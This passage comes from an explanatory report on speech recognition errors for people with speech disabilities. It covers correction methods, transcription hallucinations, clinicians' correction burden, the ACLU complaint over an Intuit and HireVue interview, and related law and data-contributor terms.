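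The fine-tuned model did equally well with another person's profile. It had learned to ignore the distracting profile, or at most to react to the presence of one, without using the facts in it. A second, smaller model, Gemma-4-E2B, did about 0.4 percentage points better with the correct profile.

Moure and colleagues argue that context is most valuable for the hardest speech. On recordings where the sound-only version of Voxtral had a WER above 40%, the WER of the version with a profile was 11.7 points lower. Using the profile only for difficult recordings would lower the overall WER by about 10%. But this comparison favours the profile, because it includes only recordings on which the sound-only version did badly. Any second model of similar quality would tend to look better on them, even without useful information about the speaker. Comparing two sound-only versions in the same way would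 show how much of the improvement comes from this selection. The method also uses the correct transcript to identify difficult recordings, and a device does not have that transcript.

Examples of a person's speech may be more useful than a description of it. Moure and colleagues cite a system based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that receives a few recordings of the same speaker along with the recording to be transcribed. It reaches a WER of about 5% on SAP speech, but on a different test, so the result is not directly comparable with theirs.

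### Learning one person's errors

A corrector might also do better if it were given the mistakes a recogniser typically makes with one speaker. Ding, Wu and Luo (2026), in *Patient-Specific Residual-Error Modeling in Personalized Mandarin Dysarthric ASR*, studied eight people with dysarthria, each with a personal model trained on 100 of their own recordings. The researchers compared each model's output with the correct text and estimated how often it replaced, dropped or added each kind of sound.

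One person supplies few errors, so they mixed the personal counts with the average of the other speakers:

p = (n + κq) / (N + κ)

Here N is how often a sound occurred, n is how often a particular error happened, q is the other speakers' rate for that error, and κ was set to 50. Suppose a speaker's "sh" came out as "s" in 10 of 50 cases, and the others' rate is 4%. The estimate is then (10 + 2) / 100, or 12%. With more data, the estimate would move closer to the speaker's own rate of 20%.

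For seven of the eight speakers, these personal estimates predicted new errors better than the other speakers' average, though the fit improved by only about 1%. The researchers then used each kind of estimate to add artificial errors to ordinary text, trained a corrector on each version, and tested both correctors on 2,000 artificially damaged texts for one speaker.

| Corrector trained on | Texts changed | Texts fully repaired | Wrong characters added | Total wrong characters |
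|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other speakers' errors | 117 | 10 | 19 | 3,031 → 3,021 |
| The speaker's own errors | 617 | 48 | 125 | 3,031 → 3,062 |

The personal corrector repaired almost five times as many texts, but it also made so many others worse that the total number of errors rose. It had learned what the mistakes look like but not when to leave a text unchanged. On 810 real transcripts, an untrained corrector's suggestions would have removed only 4% of the wrong characters, even if the correct text had been used to pick the best suggestion each time.

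### A fluent sentence that the speaker did not mean

The main risk of all these language-based remedies follows from how they choose. A system that hears a sound X and considers a sentence Y in effect weighs two things:

P(Y | X) ∝ P(X | Y) × P(Y)

The first factor is how well the sound fits the sentence, and the second is how common the sentence is. Suppose someone with slurred speech says "I took nine tablets", and the sound fits "nine" twice as well as "five". If "five" is four times as common in such sentences, the system will write "I took five tablets". With clear speech, the sound might fit "nine" a hundred times better, and the system would write "nine".

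A corrector that works only from text cannot check its corrections against the audio. It may repair most garbled words correctly and still be wrong when the speaker says something unexpected, such as a new symptom, an unfamiliar name or a refusal. Moure and colleagues call this "hallucinated correction" and consider it especially serious in communication aids. If a device reads the transcript aloud in a clear synthetic voice, the listener has no reason to doubt it, whereas a garbled word at least prompts the listener to ask again.

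This risk remains even when average accuracy improves, because the remaining errors become harder to notice. A safer design would keep the uncorrected transcript, change it only when the evidence is strong, and let the speaker choose among a few candidates. In the example of the pet on the speaker's lap, the right sentence was second on Whisper's list. But choosing it takes reading and an extra tap, which may be difficult for someone with aphasia, dementia or limited use of their hands.

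## Who bears the cost of the errors?

The evidence is strongest for the burden on the speakers themselves, who repeat commands, go back to typing or stop using a device. Fieldwork in a Danish hospital shows that correcting transcripts can also be a burden for clinicians. False statements in medical records and unfair scores in job interviews are plausible harms, but the evidence for them is weaker. The remedies also burden people with speech disabilities, who have to supply the recordings.

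### Repeating, typing or giving up

If a device fails on a share p of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the last, a user needs on average

1 / (1 − p)

attempts per command. Apple's assistant cut off 23.8% of commands from people with a moderate or severe stutter, which works out at 1.3 attempts per command. The seven people whom it cut off more than half the time would need more than two. These figures leave out wrong words. They are also optimistic, because a sentence that fails once is probably more likely to fail again.

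For someone with severe dysarthria, each repetition also takes physical effort. The German speaker who recorded 92 hours of fairy tales needed long breaks.

Many of these speakers can't easily type instead, because the condition that affects their speech also affects their hands. The Speech Accessibility Project's *Voice recognition project recruiting adults with cerebral palsy* (2024) quotes Spencer Hadbavny, who has cerebral palsy and a mild speech impairment and types only with his right hand. He finds writing a paper or an email frustrating and says that technology that understood him "would save me time and energy". This is one person's account in a recruitment article. In the test of Qwen3-ASR on the project's recordings, people with cerebral palsy had the highest error rate of any group.

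Cohn and colleagues cite earlier studies in which recognition errors left people frustrated and feeling "othered", and led some to abandon their devices. People who encounter errors early on are also less likely to use a system later, even if it has improved, so a supplier that halves its error rate may not win back the users it has already lost.

Cohn and colleagues worked with existing recordings, so they could not ask the speakers whether they had stopped using a device. Nine of their 25 speakers with dementia had used a voice assistant before, compared with 17 of the 30 cognitively normal speakers. Errors may have put some people off, but the group with dementia was also older, and a difference this large between such small groups could be due to chance.

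People who give up on voice assistants can lose help with loneliness and memory. In one study that Cohn and colleagues cite, people with dementia felt that voice assistants helped them cope with loneliness. Other projects use voice commands to record reminders for people with mild cognitive impairment. Older adults also tend to prefer speaking to typing.

An error that affects all speakers can still harm some more than others. Cohn and colleagues left out one of the 30 Alexa commands, a request to call a phone number, because it produced many errors for all the speakers. A healthy person can usually dial the number instead, but someone who relies on the assistant to phone for help may have no other way to call.

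### Who corrects the transcript?

Vase (2025), in *The Lack of Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, describes shadowing three clinicians at a Danish public hospital over three months in 2022 as they dictated notes into patients' records. Each had been using and training the speech recognition system for more than five years. They corrected its errors by hand and labelled them so that the supplier could improve its language model.

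| Clinician | Words in the notes | Corrections | Corrections per 100 words | Estimated corrections per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 5,326 | 286 | 5.4 | 477 |
| Kasper | 8,625 | 497 | 5.8 | 621 |
| Peter | 5,663 | 425 | 7.5 | 708 |

The monthly estimates are based on ten shifts and average 602 corrections. Vase did not time the corrections. If each took five seconds, the total would be about 50 minutes a month, in addition to any loss of concentration from the interruptions.

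Some of this work achieved nothing. Medical secretaries were supposed to check the labelled errors and forward them to the supplier, but a technical fault prevented this, and the system deleted the labels after a few weeks. The clinicians did not know, because they could not see their own recognition rates. Vase calls this "faux data work", meaning work on data that looks productive but improves nothing.

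The hospital's official figures also understated the problem. The developer reported an accuracy above 95% for the department, but the system started every user at 100% and lowered the score only when they made a correction. People who rarely dictated, or who left errors in the record, therefore raised the average. Vase writes that one of the three clinicians reached 95%, but all three averages were below that level. Only the upper end of John's confidence interval (95.2%) was above it.

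The three clinicians' error rates are a useful baseline, although three people in one hospital cannot represent the profession, and they were dictating in their own voices, not transcribing patients. At their rate of about six corrections per 100 words, a 200-word text needs about 12. At the lowest error rates in the September 2025 benchmark of commercial services, the same text would need about 35 corrections for a speaker with moderate dysarthria and just over 100 for one with severe dysarthria. With that many corrections, typing the text from scratch would probably be quicker for anyone who can type.

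Often a carer would have to correct the transcripts. Cohn and colleagues suggest that users and carers could do this together, and that a recogniser could learn from the corrections. This might work well for short commands, since a husband or wife often knows what the speaker usually asks for. But it would add to the work of carers who may already be doing a lot, and it would let them see everything the speaker dictates, including messages meant for someone else. The Danish case also suggests that carers who are asked to help should be able to see whether their corrections make any difference.

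### False words in a patient's record

Hospitals increasingly use software that records appointments and drafts the notes. If the software adds a sentence nobody said, it could end up in the patient's record. Koenecke and colleagues warn that such a note might list drugs nobody prescribed or give the wrong address. They also mention courtrooms, recorded prison calls and insurance claims, where an added remark about violence or illness could count against the speaker.

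In one of their recordings, a speaker described how his wife, Angela, had made him a doctor's appointment although he insisted that nothing was wrong. Whisper transcribed this correctly but then added invented health information in the question "What kind of handicap did she have?" A careful reader might notice that the question doesn't fit. Another example in the paper, "orchestra violence", is easier to catch because most readers will guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins".

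These recordings come from research interviews, and no doctor used the transcripts, so they do not show that a patient received the wrong treatment. For that to happen, the invented text would have to end up in the drafted note, the clinician would have to overlook it, and someone would have to act on it.

An invented sentence may look odd in a transcript, but a language model that summarises the conversation could turn it into a normal clinical phrase, which would be harder to spot. The model could also leave the sentence out. How often each happens would have to be measured on real notes.

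Even a very low rate of such errors could matter at this scale. Suppose a recogniser outputs words nobody said in one of every thousand sentences, and a typical appointment has 200 sentences. If these errors occur independently, about 18% of appointments would have at least one. A clinic could keep the audio so that staff can check doubtful passages, though this means storing more sensitive recordings.

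Automated dementia screening carries a similar risk. Recognition errors led one classifier to flag more healthy people as having Alzheimer's disease. This was also a research result, and no patients received a diagnosis from the program.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

Some employers ask applicants to record video answers to set questions. Software can then transcribe the answers, interpret the text and score it for qualities such as communication. A recogniser that mistranscribes the answers could lower the score of an applicant who answered well.

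In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its partners filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) about such an interview. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) concerns D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. Her speech differs from dysarthria or stuttering, but the legal questions would be much the same. She had worked for several tax seasons at Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, and received a bonus every year.

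The complaint makes separate allegations about two pieces of software. The first monitored customer calls and measured how closely employees kept to a script. D.K. scored poorly in her first year. According to the complaint, she learned in a meeting with her manager that the software was missing some of her words and counting them as departures from the script. Intuit moved her from phone calls to written chat instead of correcting the measure, although customers had rated her well.

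The second is HireVue's video interview platform, which Intuit used when D.K. applied for promotion to seasonal manager in 2024. She asked for a human captioner to follow the spoken questions. Intuit told her the platform had subtitles, but she found no option to turn them on and had to rely on automatic captions from her web browser. So she may have faced recognition errors both in the questions she read and in any transcript of her answers.

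Intuit rejected D.K. in August 2024. The following month, she received an email advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she calls that comment "deeply offensive" to a deaf woman.

Both companies deny the claims. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a trade publication, that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said the allegations were "entirely without merit" and that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

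The central factual dispute is therefore whether software scored the interview. The complaint says that HireVue's platform can score answers automatically, and that D.K. believed her feedback came from the platform because of the sender's address and the generic wording. It includes no score or transcript from her interview. Its claim that HireVue's speech recogniser was inaccurate is based on studies of other systems, one of which found that they got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. HireVue's records should show which features Intuit had switched on.

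If Friedman is right, the claim about automated scoring largely fails, but the claims about captions and call monitoring do not depend on it. The call-monitoring claim is the most specific about speech recognition because it describes a particular measure, an error her manager knew about and a change in her work. Intuit denies this allegation.

The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *AI screening systems face fresh scrutiny* that the agencies can investigate such a case and try to settle it before it reaches a court. Public Justice, one of the groups representing D.K., listed no ruling or settlement on its case page in November 2025, eight months after the filing.

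### What the law requires

For a job applicant in the United States, the most useful law is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). It requires employers to make reasonable accommodations and restricts tests that screen out disabled people. If an applicant's disability impairs their speaking, a test must measure the skill it is meant to measure, not the impairment, unless speaking is itself the skill being tested. An employer could therefore test whether customers can understand an applicant's speech, but an automatic transcript shows only whether a particular program can recognize it.

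Koenecke and colleagues think that using a biased recogniser in hiring may violate the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). HR Dive reports that the EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on AI and discrimination, but the ADA still applies. HR Dive also cites the law firm Husch Blackwell, which says employers can be liable even when another company built the tool.

The law is less settled on whether the supplier is also liable. *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports on a case against the software company Workday that includes claims of disability discrimination. The case does not concern speech, but its outcome could affect companies that sell automated interviews.

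New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools every year, but the audit does not have to cover disability. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the audit must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. A tool could reject every applicant who stutters without the audit detecting it.

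Local Law 144 also does not require employers to act on a bad result. Employers must tell applicants ten business days in advance that they use such a tool and explain how to request an accommodation, but the right to an accommodation comes from other laws. Koenecke and colleagues describe Local Law 144 and the ADA together as possible guardrails for people with aphasia, but the New York law mainly gives these applicants notice.

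Adding disability to the audit would not be simple. A submission in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) points out that many applicants do not want to disclose a disability and that employers have little data on it. An auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. If 170 people in 100,000 have dysarthria, they would make up about 0.17% of a typical pool of applicants.

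A direct test would avoid this problem. An auditor could have people with dysarthria, aphasia or a stutter record good answers to interview questions, ask typical speakers to give the same answers, and compare the scores. The city already lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few past applicants.

Enforcement has been poor even for the groups that the audit covers. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing problems with handling complaints and inaccurate checks on employers, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. In Illinois, by contrast, the Human Rights Act has since January 2026 prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). This ban doesn't depend on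 which groups an auditor has to count, but somebody still has to discover the discrimination and prove it.

The European Accessibility Act covers products and services, not hiring, and has applied since June 2025 to smartphones, computers, online shops and consumer banking, among others. Products that use speech must offer another way to control them. This helps people who can press a button or type, but does little for those who depend on speech because their hands are affected. None of these laws sets a maximum error rate for speech recognition.

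### What contributors give and what they receive

The remedies that work best require recordings of disordered speech, which only the people affected can supply. The Speech Accessibility Project's *Conduct research through the project* describes a collection of 1,090 hours from about 1,130 people, an average of just under an hour each.

Producing that hour takes much longer. Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, a recruitment page from a maker of communication devices, asks stroke survivors for 600 recordings within three months and estimates that this takes about seven hours. Participants can earn up to $180, or about $26 an hour, and a helper up to $90. At these rates, the whole collection would have cost about $200,000 in payments to speakers and at most another $100,000 for helpers. This estimate excludes staff, transcription and secure storage, and the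 actual payments may differ because other groups may have different terms.

Contributors' protection relies heavily on contracts. Staff remove identifying details before companies receive the recordings, according to Parkinson's News Today's *Project working to improve speech recognition software seeks patients*. Researchers must also promise not to identify anyone, to protect the recordings from theft, and to delete a person's data if that person withdraws and the project tells them to, according to the Speech Accessibility Project's *FAQ on using our data*.

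Removing a name does not disguise a voice, and friends or colleagues may easily recognise an unusual one. Anyone who stole the recordings would also have plenty of speech to imitate. Singh and colleagues cloned dysarthric voices from about seven seconds of speech each, and this collection has nearly an hour per person.

Other projects offer less control. The consent form of HeardAI, which also collects speech recordings, compares with SAP's terms as follows:

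| | SAP | HeardAI |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum payment | $180 for stroke survivors | $50 |
| Time of payment | in stages during the recording | after the team has checked the recordings |
| Withdrawal | users of the data must delete it when the project tells them to | impossible once the person has submitted the recordings |

The payments are not directly comparable without the number of hours HeardAI asks for. HeardAI explains its rule on withdrawal in its form by saying that recordings become part of datasets and models and are hard to separate out again. SAP faces the same technical problem. A company can delete a file, but the file still affects any model already trained on it unless the company retrains that model without it.

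Privacy laws can also exclude people from speech data collection. The University of Illinois runs the Speech Accessibility Project, but the project cannot recruit in Illinois, Texas or Washington because of state privacy laws. People in those states cannot be paid for taking part or make sure the collection includes voices like theirs.

Companies gain directly from the recordings. Microsoft reports accuracy gains of 18 to 60% from the Speech Accessibility Project's data, though the range is hard to interpret without details of the tests. Rachid Riad of Callyope, a French company that entered the 2025 competition, told the project that the recordings also improved recognition on the company's internal data in several languages. Callyope analyses patients' speech to monitor mental health and cognitive symptoms. Patients may benefit from that, but some contributors may feel differently about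 this use than about helping phones recognise their owners' speech.

Contributors also have reasons besides money for taking part. Hadbavny thinks the project lets people with cerebral palsy play an active role in improving the technology. Ethan Henderson, a former singer with Parkinson's disease, told Parkinson's News Today that he was honoured to participate. Both comments come from articles that encourage others to join, so people who declined or regretted taking part may see it differently.

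In the position paper *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) argue for giving contributors more say. They object that a few companies design and own the main models, and that developers average out variations in voice without asking the speakers. They also warn of "diversity-washing", in which a company includes a group in its data without serving that group any better. They propose instead that communities own the data and help build the models. Te Hiku Media has done this for speech recognition in Māori, and the Mozilla Data Collective now lets communities charge for their data.

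These examples may be hard to copy for dysarthria, because Māori speakers share a language and have their own institutions, while people with dysarthria have many different diagnoses and often no organisation in common. People who stutter already have their own associations, which could negotiate terms. A smaller step would be to let contributors choose which uses they allow, such as voice assistants but not health monitoring. If each group kept its recordings separate, however, developers would lose some of the benefit of training across conditions, which helped people with ALS in the 2025 competition.

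### What do developers gain from fixing the errors?

Developers have little commercial reason to reduce errors on disordered speech if they look only at average accuracy. Suppose a service cuts the word error rate for people with dysarthria from 35% to 17.5%. If these people produce 0.17% of the speech it handles, its overall error rate falls by only 0.03 percentage points. The same effort spent on noisy rooms or common accents would probably improve the average far more and win more customers.

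There are also practical obstacles to fixing the errors. Speakers get tired, their health data is private, and some fixes slow a device down for everyone else. Someone also has to transcribe speech that most people find hard to understand.

Large companies have nevertheless paid for some of the work. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft all support the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP), according to its newsletter page, *Subscribing to*. Google also recruited its own volunteers for Euphonia and offered them a gift card, according to *Do you have impaired speech and want to help Google*, a post by Cher_Alumni on a forum run by the disability charity Scope. A shared collection is better for the speakers, because one set of recordings can serve five companies and many researchers.

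A lack of data is also a weaker excuse than it used to be. Tobin and colleagues improved a general model with only about 1,200 hours of disordered speech. SAP's collection is now almost that large, and other companies can apply to use it by signing the agreement and sending a one-page proposal.

Access to the recordings does not guarantee better products. The Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions* state that each supporting company is committed to using the data to improve its own voice recognition. That commitment includes no accuracy target or deadline, so contributors have no agreed standard for judging whether a company has kept it.
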